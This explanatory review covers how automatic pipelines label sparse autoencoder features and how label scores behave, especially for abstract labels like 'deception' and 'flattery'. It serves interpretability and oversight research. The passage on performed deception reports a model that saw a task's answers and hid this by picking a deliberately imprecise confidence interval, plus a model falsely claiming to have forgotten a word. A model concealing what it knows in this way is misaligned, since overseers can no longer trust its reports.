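# The reliability of automatic labels for abstract and evaluative sparse autoencoder features

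## How does an automatic pipeline name a feature?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers attach to a language model to split the model's internal activity into parts that a person can understand, called *features*. Each feature is zero on most text and active on some. Training gives each feature a number but no name. To learn what a feature responds to, researchers collect texts on which it is active and have another language model write a short description of them, called a *label*. Labels range from "Golden Gate Bridge" to "deception" and "sycophantic praise", and AI companies now consult them when they examine how a model behaves. Anyone can check the "Golden Gate Bridge" label against a handful of texts, but "deception" is much harder to check and more important to get right.

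### What a sparse autoencoder does

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, usually several thousand, called the activation vector. Individual numbers usually don't stand for one thing, since single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, starts from the usual explanation that concepts correspond to directions in the space of activation vectors. On this account, a model can hold more concepts than the space has dimensions because many of these directions are almost at right angles to each other.

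An SAE is a way of searching for those directions. Its first half, the encoder, computes the activation strength of each feature *i* from the activation vector *x*:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^{\mathrm{enc}}_{i} \cdot x + b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i\right)$$

Here $W^{\mathrm{enc}}_{i}$ is a direction that the encoder has learned and $b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i$ is an offset. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so a feature is either off or on with some positive strength. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the vector from whichever of the *F* features are on:

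$$\hat{x} = b^{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, W^{\mathrm{dec}}_{i}$$

Each feature contributes its own direction $W^{\mathrm{dec}}_{i}$, multiplied by its strength, and the sum $\hat{x}$ should come close to the original *x*. Training minimises the squared difference between the two plus a penalty that grows with the strength of every active feature. The penalty keeps most features at zero, which is what "sparse" means. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In all three, an average token activated fewer than 300 features, and the rebuilt vectors accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity at that layer, leaving up to 35% that the features did not capture.

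This training objective rewards a compact and accurate copy of the activations, regardless of what they mean. Templeton and colleagues call it only a proxy for the interpretability they want. They hope each feature will match a concept with an English name. Features often do, but somebody has to examine each one to find out.

SAEs have too many features for people to inspect each one. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives 16,384 to 262,144 features as the typical size of an SAE and notes that earlier studies usually inspected around a hundred by hand. Each SAE also covers only one place in the model. The SAEs used in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) include some with about 131,000 features for each of the 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized Google model, which makes about 5.5 million features in total.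 At five minutes per feature, one person would need more than two centuries of full-time work to inspect them all.

### From examples to a label

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI addressed this in 2023 by giving GPT-4 texts on which a single neuron of the older model GPT-2 was active and having it propose what the neuron responded to. According to *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic extended the method to SAE features in the same year. Paulo and colleagues, most of them at the research group EleutherAI, then rebuilt it as cheap open-source software called delphi. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that the OpenAI and EleutherAI systems dominate current practice.

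The EleutherAI pipeline first runs the model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of mostly web text, in stretches of 256 tokens, and records where each feature is active. In the 131,000-feature SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, 15% of the features in an average layer never fired on this sample, and 30% fired no more than 200 times. The explainer may therefore have few or no examples of a feature for something rare in ordinary web text.

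For each remaining feature, the software picks 40 activating examples of 32 tokens each, or roughly two dozen words. The label depends a good deal on whether it picks the most strongly activating examples or a spread across the whole range. Paulo and colleagues judged 32 tokens to be enough for most features, but they expected features that depend on longer stretches of text to be labelled badly, and left those for later work. The limit matters for a concept such as deception, since a lie may only become apparent several paragraphs later.

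The examples then go to the *explainer*, here Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta. Each example appears in full, with double angle brackets around the active tokens, followed by a list of their activation strengths. Paulo and colleagues instruct the explainer to describe concisely what the examples have in common, without listing several possible interpretations. They also tell it that it need not mention uninformative examples. Every feature therefore gets a single phrase, even one whose examples share no clear pattern, and readers cannot tell from the phrase how many of the 40 examples fit it.

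The explainer also gets a few worked examples before it starts. In one, the marked phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and the sample answer is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment". The phrases are clearly idioms, but the positive sentiment is an interpretation of the tone of three sentence fragments, so the example demonstrates how to go beyond the marked words.

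Paulo and colleagues use as an illustration a real feature whose activating examples include "will return to about its", "a return of responsibility", "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". A person would probably label it "going back". The explainer wrote "prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change", and added that these often indicate "a return, reversal, or shift in position, state, or context". The label is sensible but imprecise in two ways. It includes movement and change unrelated to returning, and it restricts the feature to prepositions and verbs, although "return" in "a return of responsibility" is a noun.

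The last step determines whether such looseness counts against a label. Another language model, the *scorer*, receives the label and further texts, and predicts which texts or tokens the feature is active on. The more accurate the predictions, the higher the label's score. For the "return" feature, the further texts include a sentence about needing to go back and one about the term "regression". In most of these experiments the scorer was again Llama 3.1 70B. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues note in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) that most evaluations of SAE interpretability now use one model to explain features and one to score the explanations. Kim and colleagues call this method self-referential because language models both write the descriptions and check them, and there is no list of correct answers to compare either with.

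A label can therefore mislead for different reasons. The explainer may describe good examples badly. The scorer may give a poor description a high score or a sound one a low score. The feature may also respond to a jumble of things, in which case no wording would be right. We cannot distinguish these cases from the score alone, whether it is high or low.

The pipeline's main advantage is its low cost. Paulo and colleagues estimate that writing labels costs $200 per million features. An announcement by EleutherAI gave higher figures for labeling 1.5 million features of GPT-2: $1,300 with Llama 3.1 and $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both less than a cent per feature, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

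Many of these labels end up on Neuronpedia, an open-source platform where visitors can browse features and *steer* with them by raising or lowering a feature while the model runs and watching the output change. Paulo and colleagues worked with Neuronpedia to release their labels for Gemma and Llama. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has built SAEs for Llama 3. At OpenAI, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) used SAE features in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* to study why models produce misaligned answers. Some of this labelling is partly manual. For OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, researchers interpreted the strongest examples partly by hand and partly with GPT-5. At Anthropic, Templeton and colleagues mostly found features of interest by writing a prompt on the topic and seeing which ones responded. They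 then used the automatic labels as a kind of "variable name" to see at a glance what each candidate was supposed to represent.

### Abstract and evaluative labels

If a feature fires only on the name "Robert", its label refers to a string of letters, and a text search is enough to check it. But even a feature tied to one word can receive a label that is too general. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports a feature that fires on the word "Hates" in film titles. An existing labelling method had described it as responding to third-person singular verbs, but texts written to fit that description did not activate it at all.

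An *abstract* feature is one whose proposed concept depends on the meaning of a passage rather than on particular words. Hedging is an example, because a writer can hedge with "perhaps" but also with "I would not bet on it", and no list of words covers every way of doing it. *SharedSAE* (2026), which describes a single set of features shared by several language models, includes one labelled "epistemic hedging: conjecture and possibility". Several of the texts that activate it hedge with common words such as "perhaps", "may be" and "probably". These words are *cues*, which often accompany the concept but are not the concept itself. A feature that responded only to the cues would produce much the same examples as one that responded to hedging. The same feature's top-ranked text for one of the models, Llama 3.2, is an unhedged statement about workers at a steel plant in Sydney.

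The definition needs the word "proposed" because the label can be abstract even when the feature is not. When an explainer labels a feature that responds to "Hates" as "third-person singular verbs", it proposes a broad category for a very concrete feature.

*Evaluative* features are those whose labels express a judgement of conduct or quality. Templeton and colleagues labelled one such feature "sycophantic praise", and *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), a critical examination of their work, classes it as very abstract, far more so than the Golden Gate Bridge feature. The texts that activate it most are lavish compliments, several of them to rulers, such as "Your wisdom is unquestionable" or a toast to the "greatest, and most popular Emperor Nero". The words show that these texts are praise, but "sycophantic" adds that the speaker does not mean it or wants something in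 return. A reader can only judge that from the situation, because a sincere admirer might use the same sentences.

The same difficulty arises with "flattery". *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) describes sycophancy as a composite that is easy to confuse with politeness, overt flattery or cheerfulness. In that study, a language model rated 175 responses, written to show seven increasing levels of sycophancy, on several such attributes from 0 to 4. Overt flattery rose by about 0.83 points per level, while agreement with the user's beliefs, arguably the more harmful part, rose by 0.15. A feature labeled "flattery" could be tracking any of these attributes, and the more overt ones are the easiest to see in a short example.

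Some judgements are easier to check. "Error in code" is also a verdict on quality, but a program either runs or fails. Templeton and colleagues could therefore test their code error feature by changing the surface form and keeping the concept fixed. The feature fired on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in three programming languages and on a division by zero, but not on "rihgt" in an English sentence. Flattery has no such check, so an equivalent test would require first deciding which compliments are insincere.

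### Mentioning, containing and performing

The one-word label "deception" is also ambiguous because text and models can involve deception in three different senses.

A text can *mention* deception without deceiving anyone, as a newspaper report on a fraud trial or an essay on lying does. A text can also *contain* a deception, as a scam email does, usually without the word "deceive" or anything like it. Often the words alone do not show whether a text is deceptive. "The parcel never arrived" is a lie or an honest complaint depending on where the parcel is, and a reader cannot tell that from a 32-token excerpt. Finally, a model can *perform* a deception by leading the person it is talking to into a belief that the model represents as false.

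Features do not necessarily match these distinctions. Templeton and colleagues found that the same feature often responds both to discussion of a thing and to instances of it. Their feature for security vulnerabilities, for example, fires on prose about vulnerabilities and on code that contains them. They see this as encouraging, since a feature learned from discussion might also detect real instances. They also warn that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different.

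Safety researchers mostly care about deception that the model itself performs, and the labelling pipeline is least informative about this kind. Its examples come from existing text, so they can at most show that a feature responds to mentions of deception or to deception by people and characters in the text. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on data that included no conversations in the format Claude uses with its users. When they asked the model to "forget" a word, it replied that it had, although its architecture does not allow this. They noticed a feature that was active just before this false answer, and its label referred to internal conflicts and dilemmas rather than deception.

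In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a more serious episode in which the model accidentally found the correct answers to a task. It then chose a confidence interval that was narrow, but not so narrow as to reveal that it had seen them. Features relating to "avoiding suspicion" and "strategic manipulation" were active as it did so. In this case, the model's written reasoning already shows the concealment. Detecting it without that reasoning would require features that fire when a model deceives, but not when it merely reads or writes about deceit. Examples from a text corpus cannot establish that a feature meets this condition.

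## What do simulation, detection and fuzzing scores measure?

The three common methods for scoring a label test different predictions. In simulation, the scorer estimates how strongly the feature fires on each token. In detection, it decides whether the feature fires anywhere in a text. In fuzzing, it sees a text with some tokens marked and decides whether the feature fires on those tokens. The same label can do well on one task and badly on another, so a score of 0.8 means little unless the method is named.

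EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad because it covers many other texts as well as every activating one. The label "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow because it leaves out "won't stop". A good score should be lower for both kinds of error.

### Simulation

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata et al., 2023) introduced simulation to score the labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4, prompted separately as the *simulator*, reads the label and a text without the activations and predicts each token's activation on a scale from 0 to 10. The software averages the possible values, weighted by the probability GPT-4 assigns to each, so if 4 and 8 each have a probability of one half, the prediction is 6.

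The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations $a_t$ and the predicted ones $\hat a_t$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

The bars denote averages. OpenAI's code pools the tokens of all the scoring texts before it computes the correlation (Chen, 2026, *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*). A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations, and 0 means there is no linear relation. The correlation ignores scale, so the simulator's predictions can range from 0 to 10 even though the feature's activations may run to 50.

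Suppose the simulator is given the correct label, "the word 'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'", and the sentence "Please don't stop the music now". The numbers in this example are invented, and for simplicity each word counts as one token.

| | Please | don't | stop | the | music | now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

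Both rows average 2. The numerator is 57 and each sum under a square root is 66, so the score is 57/66, or about 0.86. The simulator put the peak on the right token but placed the weaker activation before "stop" instead of after it.

If the simulator instead gets the broad label, "the word 'stop'", and predicts 9 on "stop" and 0 everywhere else, the score on this sentence rises to 0.94. The label's error lowers the score only when the test includes a text such as "The bus will stop here today", where the feature is inactive but the simulator again predicts 9 on "stop". Over the two sentences together, the broad label's score drops to 0.61, while the correct label scores 0.88 if the simulator predicts only zeros for the bus sentence.

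A simulation score therefore depends heavily on which texts go into it. Bills and colleagues used a mix called *top-and-random*: some texts with the neuron's highest activations and some drawn at random. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in a set of class notes titled *Automated Interpretability*, explain that neurons fire so rarely that a random sample is seldom representative. If a feature is active in one text in 1,000, a random sample of 100 texts will contain no activating text about nine times out of ten. Adding the top texts solves that problem, but the random texts will rarely include anything like the sentence about the bus. EleutherAI therefore describes simulation as biased toward recall, because a simulator could mark "stop" in every context and still achieve a high correlation.

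Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) measured this bias in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. Using inputs with known concepts, they doubled the number of inputs a correct label covers by adding random wrong ones, then checked whether the score fell by at least 0.001, a very lenient test. Ordinary correlation, computed on a uniform sample, fell for more than 99.9% of the neurons they tried in vision and language models, but correlation on a top-and-random sample fell for only about 60%. They also tested neurons whose function was known, such as the output neurons of a classifier. There, ordinary correlation ranked right labels above wrong ones better than any other metric, and the top-and-random version did worse than most. The problem therefore comes from the sampling rather than from correlation itself.

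Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used correlation as a substitute for a more demanding test, *ablation scoring*, which replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulated values while the model runs and measures how much the model's output changes. The score is 1 if the output doesn't change, and 0 if it changes as much as it would if the neuron's average activation were used instead. According to Atkinson and Feucht, this test took too much computation for regular use, and correlation was a reasonable proxy. Bills and colleagues also considered whether a label might help the simulator through a code that people couldn't read, and they checked that people do prefer the labels with higher scores.

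In its summary of *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, OpenAI reports that the vast majority of the labels for GPT-2's 307,200 neurons scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons, or roughly one in 300, had labels that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI takes such a score to mean that the label accounts for most of the neuron's *top-activating* behaviour, but says that most of these neurons are not very interesting.

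### Detection and fuzzing

SAE features are zero on almost every token, so predicting a feature mostly means predicting whether it is on. Paulo and colleagues therefore argue that a label should work as a yes-or-no classifier. A predictor that gave the feature's average strength wherever it was on, and zero elsewhere, would capture most of the variance. Predicting the exact strength on each token, which is why simulation takes so much compute, adds comparatively little.

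In detection, the scorer receives the label and five texts in shuffled order, with nothing marked in them, and returns a list of ones and zeros. It does not have to say where in a text the feature fires. For their main comparisons, Paulo and colleagues scored each label on 100 activating texts, ten from each tenth of the feature's activation range, and 100 texts on which the feature was inactive. The result is a balanced accuracy:

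$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{label sensitivity} + \text{label specificity}\right)$$

*Label sensitivity* is the share of activating texts that the scorer picks out using the label. *Label specificity* is the share of other texts, called *negative examples*, that it correctly excludes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a scorer using the label for the "don't stop" feature picks out 70 of the 100 activating texts and excludes 95 of the 100 negative examples. The label's detection score is then (0.70 + 0.95)/2 = 0.825, whereas guessing would give 0.5.

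Averaging the accuracy on activating texts and negatives matters when the two groups differ in size. EleutherAI's first version of the test used 50 activating texts and 20 negatives. A scorer that answered "yes" every time would have been right on 71% of the texts, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5. Van der Ben and colleagues instead report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random activating text ranks above a random negative, with ties counting half. When the scorer only answers yes or no, AUC equals balanced accuracy.

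Paulo and colleagues tested labels for several hundred features of Gemma 2 9B. The median label scored 0.74 on detection and 0.76 on fuzzing, compared with a median of 0.51 on each for labels assigned at random. A quarter of the labels scored about 0.85 or more. By these standards, the invented label's 0.825 would be a good score.

But a label with a good score can still be nearly always wrong when someone uses it to search ordinary text. If the feature is active in one text in 1,000, a million texts contain 1,000 activating ones, and the invented label finds 700 of them. It also matches 5% of the other 999,000, or 49,950 texts, so only 1.4% of its matches activate the feature. Balanced accuracy stays high because it gives the rare activating texts as much weight as all the others together. For the same reason, it barely falls when a label becomes too broad. If a perfect label for this feature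 is expanded to cover twice as many texts by adding random wrong ones, half of its matches are false, but its balanced accuracy falls only from 1 to 0.9995. The ordinary correlation falls from 1 to about 0.71. In the test by Oikarinen and colleagues, balanced accuracy detected the added inputs for just 54% of neurons. The failures were concentrated among neurons that rarely fire, as SAE features are designed to do.

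Random negatives make it even easier for a broad label to score well. Almost none of them contain the word "stop", so the label "the word 'stop'" would reject nearly all of them, and its measured specificity would be very high. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that random negatives cannot show whether a feature responds to a token in general or only in a particular context. They suggest using *hard negatives* instead, such as texts that activate a similar feature but not the one being tested.

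In fuzzing, double angle brackets mark some of the tokens in a text, and the scorer judges whether every marked token fits the label. Some of the marks are deliberately wrong. In EleutherAI's original version, all the texts activated the feature. For each tenth of the activation range, the software marked the active tokens in five texts and random inactive tokens in two more. The scorer therefore couldn't rely on a text's topic and had to know which tokens mattered. EleutherAI found that the scorer was very bad at spotting the wrong marks and suspected that the task was too hard.

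Later versions of fuzzing put the wrong marks in texts where the feature is inactive. According to Chen, the fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia stores for GPT-2 features work this way, with twenty activating texts and five inactive ones for each feature. This probably makes the task easier, because a scorer can reject a marked text based on its subject alone. Chen also shows that a rule that doesn't use the label can find the answer from the position of the marks.

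The worked examples that Paulo and colleagues give the scorer show how loosely a label can fit even a simple feature. The label is about words for American football positions, "specifically the tight end position". In the detection version, the example answer lists a text about tackles and guards as a match but not one about a defensive end. No consistent reading of the label gives that result, because a broad reading would include both texts and a narrow one would exclude both. In the fuzzing version, a text counts as correct even though the marks include the "end" of "Defensive end".

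Papers use the same names for tests that differ in these details. Van der Ben and colleagues test detection on the ten most strongly activating texts and ten random ones, instead of the whole activation range, so a label that fits only the strongest activations scores higher in their test. They define simulation token by token, as Bills and colleagues did, but in the prompt they print, they ask for one number per text. Detection scores of 0.8 from two different papers may therefore not be comparable.

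### When the scores disagree

Detection tests whether a label describes the right kind of passage, while fuzzing and simulation test whether it identifies the right tokens. Paulo and colleagues computed several scores for the same 800 labels. The Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two scores rank the labels, was 0.75 between fuzzing and simulation, 0.73 between fuzzing and detection, and only 0.44 between detection and simulation.

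A high fuzzing score with a low detection score usually means that the label describes the right kind of word but not when the feature fires on it. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature of Gemma 2 9B labelled "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", often in a formal tone. It scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing. The feature fires on "is" in sentences like "For instance, this is technically correct syntax". When the "is" was marked, the scorer accepted it as a linking verb. Without marks, it rejected such sentences and accepted others in which the feature did not fire, including one about a neuroscientist who calls some research a tour de force. Most English sentences contain linking verbs, so the label does little to identify which sentences activate the feature.

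The reverse pattern, high detection and low fuzzing, suggests that the label correctly describes the subject of the text but not the tokens on which the feature fires. For example, a feature might fire on the full stop after each step of a recipe and have the label "cooking instructions". Detection would go well, because a scorer can easily recognise recipes. In fuzzing, however, the scorer would have to decide whether a marked full stop is a cooking instruction. Paulo and colleagues report a similar real case, though with different scores. A feature whose label refers to verbs, prepositions and adverbs of movement or progression did well (0.74) on a score that compares the label only with whole passages, but its simulation score was 0.04. In one text, the feature fired in the phrase "to close down", while the simulator predicted activity on "waited" and on a different "to". The label still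 captured something real about the activating texts, which mostly mentioned motion.

Low fuzzing scores are harder to interpret for an abstract label such as "deception", because no single word in a lie is obviously the deceptive one.

Simulation tests more strictly than fuzzing whether a label identifies the tokens that activate a feature. A feature labelled as responding to web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. In fuzzing, the scorer mostly had to distinguish marked links from other marked text. The simulator had to predict which part of each address activated the feature, which the label didn't specify.

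### Rubrics, human ratings and costs

Another approach is to have a model grade how well the label fits each activating text. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Opus a scale from 0 to 3:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The feature's description is irrelevant to the whole text |
| 1 | It relates to the text only vaguely, or to a part away from the highlighted words |
| 2 | It relates loosely to the highlighted words, or to the text near them |
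| 3 | It cleanly identifies the activating text |

Claude rated about 1,000 activations for each of four features, including the Golden Gate Bridge feature and one for transit infrastructure. The strong activations all fitted their labels very well. Weaker ones fitted less well. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature seems to fire weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. Templeton and colleagues chose features with straightforward interpretations to make the ratings more reliable, and they note that more abstract features are harder to assess this way.

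Templeton and colleagues describe the rubric as a measure of specificity, meaning that the concept is present whenever the feature is active. In the terms used for detection, this is closer to label sensitivity, since Claude rated only activating texts. A label that also fits thousands of inactive texts therefore loses little or nothing in its score. They had more trouble testing whether the feature fires reliably on texts that match the label, because such texts were difficult to generate without bias. As a basic check, they ran the Golden Gate Bridge feature on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and it fired strongly on all of them.

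Paulo and colleagues used a similar four-point scale to compare automatic scores with human judgement. People rated how well 81 labels described their texts, with 700 texts in total and at least five per label. The comparison also included two scores that need less computation. The *surprisal* score measures whether a label helps a language model predict activating texts more than it helps with negative ones. The *embedding* score measures whether a small model that turns texts into vectors places the label closer to activating texts than to negative ones.

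| Score | Spearman correlation with human ratings | Cost per 100,000 features, with Llama 3.1 70B unless stated |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | $676 |
| Simulation | 0.60 | $3,600 to $18,700 |
| Detection | 0.59 | $588 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 | not given |
| Embedding | 0.32 | about $50, with a small embedding model |

With only 81 labels, the order of the top three is uncertain. If the true correlation were 0.60, samples of this size would typically give values from about 0.44 to 0.72, a range that includes all three. The gap between them and the two scores that need less compute is more convincing. The rating scale may also favour fuzzing, because its top grade was for labels that describe "the activation of the tokens". Like Claude's rubric, it measures whether a label fits a given text and is not designed to catch a label that fits too many other texts.

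Two later comparisons found closer agreement between models and people, though on different tasks. In *C²R* (2026), a paper on training better SAEs, three human annotators repeated the labelling and scoring procedure for 30 features. GPT-5-mini gave the same answer as the annotators 97.3% of the time, but the resulting scores had a Pearson correlation of only 0.74. Individual answers can agree often while the scores differ, especially if most of the texts are easy negatives. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) used no labels. A human and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each saw five texts, four of which activated a feature, and picked the one that did not belong. Their accuracies across 56 features had a Spearman correlation of 0.85. Both did exactly the same task, unlike the human and the model in the earlier comparison. The test measures whether a feature's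 examples belong together, so a feature with a bad label or none can pass it.

The cost estimates assume 100 texts per feature. The lower figure for simulation also assumes that the model processes each text in one pass, which requires access to its probabilities for the tokens in the prompt. Providers of the leading closed models do not offer this access. Without it, simulation has to run one token at a time, which costs about 30 times as much as detection or fuzzing. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this would cost $219,100 per 100,000 features, compared with $6,200 for fuzzing. Detection and fuzzing still cost far more than writing the labels, roughly 30 times as much in the case of detection.

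*FADE* (Puri, Jain et al., 2025) adds a score called *purity*, which measures whether the texts that activate a feature most strongly express the labelled concept. A language model first rates texts as expressing the concept clearly, partly or not at all. The software drops the partial cases, ranks the rest by activation strength and computes the average precision, which is high if the texts that express the concept come first. Purity is low when a feature responds to several unrelated things and the label names only one of them.

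Puri and colleagues used it to check published labels for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The labels came from an explainer trained to produce labels with high simulation scores. The 10% of labels with the highest simulation scores did only slightly better than the whole sample on two other measures, and they did worse on purity.

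## Do abstract and evaluative features score worse, and why?

A search of the literature found no study that directly tests whether abstract features score worse than concrete ones. Such a test would measure how abstract each feature is, without relying on its label, and compare the result with the label's score. The indirect evidence gives little reason to think that abstract features score worse in general, even though judging whether something is flattery seems harder than spotting a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge. But the scoring methods have weaknesses that affect abstract labels more than concrete ones, and one of them can make an accurate evaluative label score worse than an inaccurate label that only names the topic.

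### Indirect evidence

Templeton and colleagues call abstract features harder to assess quantitatively, but they don't say that these features score worse. In earlier work, Anthropic's researchers had studied features for definite sets of tokens, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. They could test such a label by calculating how likely those tokens were, compared with the rest of the vocabulary, when the feature was active. This does not work for a concept like sarcasm, which has no definite set of tokens. But the difficulty of measuring a score can make it too high as easily as too low.

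Two later studies collected what a direct test needs, a level of abstraction and an interpretability score for each feature, but did not combine them. In *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o sort 100 features from each of several SAEs into low-level, high-level and undiscernible, and rate each feature's interpretability from 1 to 5. They report the average rating for each SAE, which was above 4.4 for their own design, but not for each level. Even a breakdown by level would be weak evidence about flattery features, because the high-level group includes sentence patterns such as "more [X] than [Y]".

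In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a stricter definition. For each of 1,000 randomly chosen features per SAE, a language model read ten strongly activating texts. A feature counted as high-level if at least six of the texts shared a stable concept or function and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or a punctuation pattern, was enough to explain them. In a standard SAE, 17.2% of features passed, compared with 34.8% in an SAE trained on activations averaged over a stretch of text.

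Wang and colleagues also scored 1,000 labels for each SAE, but report only the averages. If abstract features had much worse labels, SAEs with more of them should tend to have lower averages. But among three variants of a related design, the one with the largest share of high-level features had the best label scores. Three variants are too few to settle the question, and the conditions unusually favoured abstract labels because the explainer was instructed to look for topic, style or intent and to ignore trigger words.

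Other studies of low-scoring features found mostly fragments. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (*Binary Autoencoder*, 2025) covers a relative of the SAE and lists three kinds of low-scoring feature: pieces of words, function words in similar surroundings, and tokens that share characters. Even people see nothing in common between some of the word pieces, and the explainer produces irrelevant labels for them. By contrast, the label "modal auxiliary verbs expressing ability or possibility" received a perfect score. Possibility is an abstract idea, but English has only about ten modal verbs, so a scorer can treat the label as a word list.

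*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares stable features, which tend to reappear when researchers retrain an SAE from a different random starting point, with unstable ones, which do not. The share of labels with a perfect detection score was about 4.5 times as large among the stable features. Stable features more often concern phrases, grammatical roles or broader groups of meaning, while unstable ones mostly respond to punctuation and pieces of words. This is evidence against the idea that scores fall steadily as features become more abstract. It does not show that a label like "deception" would score well, because a feature for conjunctions is still much easier to check than one for lies.

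Vagueness may matter more than abstractness, judging by some labels that Paulo and colleagues published. They showed labels for several features active on one ordinary sentence, without selecting them by score. One feature in the first layer of Gemma 2 9B was labeled as adjectives for a person's expertise, such as "skilled" and "qualified". It scored 0.88 on detection and 0.83 on fuzzing. The label is evaluative, but a short list of adjectives covers most of it. Another feature in the same layer was labeled as nouns for "people, places, ideas, or concepts", a description that fits almost any text. It scored only 0.68 on detection and 0.56 on fuzzing.

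*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tests labels of features that clearly respond to meaning, since they fire on the same content in English and Russian. It reports that the labels generalise poorly to other languages and scripts, even though they name fairly concrete topics, such as "political leaders" and "diseases and conditions". The study attributes the failures to the features rather than to either of the two models that wrote the labels, and suggests that much depends on how well the model being interpreted represents each script. The label of a feature that tracks meaning can therefore fail for reasons unrelated to abstractness.

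Sorting features by their labels would not produce a reliable test either, because a label can make a feature for a single word look abstract. *SAEVerbalizer* compares its own labels with those on Neuronpedia, where one feature is labelled "lasting, enduring, eternal states" although its strongest token is consistently "forever". Another, labelled "energetic social activities and atmospheres", activates most strongly on "lively". A fair comparison needs a measure of abstractness based on the feature itself.

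### How much context does a feature depend on?

*Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (Lin, Sondhi and Qi, 2026) proposes *feature nonlocality* as a measure of abstractness. It describes how widely the tokens that influence a feature are spread. A feature for the name "Robert" should depend almost entirely on that name, while a feature for a doubtful tone should depend on words throughout a passage.

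The calculation starts from a token *T* on which feature *a* fires with strength $z_a(T)$. For each token *t* up to and including *T*, it measures how much a tiny change in that token's input vector $\mathbf{x}_t$ would change the feature's activation:

$$J_a(t) = \left\lVert \frac{\partial z_a(T)}{\partial \mathbf{x}_t} \right\rVert_2^2$$

Dividing each influence by the total gives shares that add up to 1:

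$$p_a(t) = \frac{J_a(t)}{\sum_{t' \le T} J_a(t')}$$

The nonlocality is the entropy of these shares, in bits:

$$H_a = -\sum_{t \le T} p_a(t)\,\log_2 p_a(t)$$

The entropy is 0 if a single token has all the influence, 1 bit if two tokens share it equally, and 5 bits if 32 tokens do. In general, influence spread evenly over $2^H$ tokens gives an entropy of *H* bits. Lin and colleagues usually average over a feature's 32 strongest activations and look back over 128 tokens, so the maximum is 7 bits. The calculation doesn't require a language model to read or judge any text.

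These features all come from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The last column gives the number of evenly weighted tokens that would have the same entropy.

| Automatic label | Nonlocality in bits | Equivalent number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| References to individuals named Robert | 0.98 | 2 |
| Conditional language indicating possibility or potential outcomes | 1.44 | 3 |
| Positive affirmations and expressions of approval | 1.55 | 3 |
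| Emotional expressions and reactions related to disappointment and frustration | 3.58 | 12 |
| References to specific individuals or names | 4.76 | 27 |
| Conditional language and uncertainty expressions | 5.09 | 34 |

The two labels about conditional language are nearly the same, but one feature depends on about three tokens and the other on about 34. Lin and colleagues illustrate the problem with two imagined features whose descriptions are both about "beauty". One fires on the word itself, and the other fires when a passage describes a beautiful scene, whether or not the word appears. Someone who reads only the descriptions cannot tell which is which. The label about approval shows how an evaluative label in particular can mislead. It sounds like a judgement about a speaker's attitude, but the feature depends on hardly more context than the one for "Robert".

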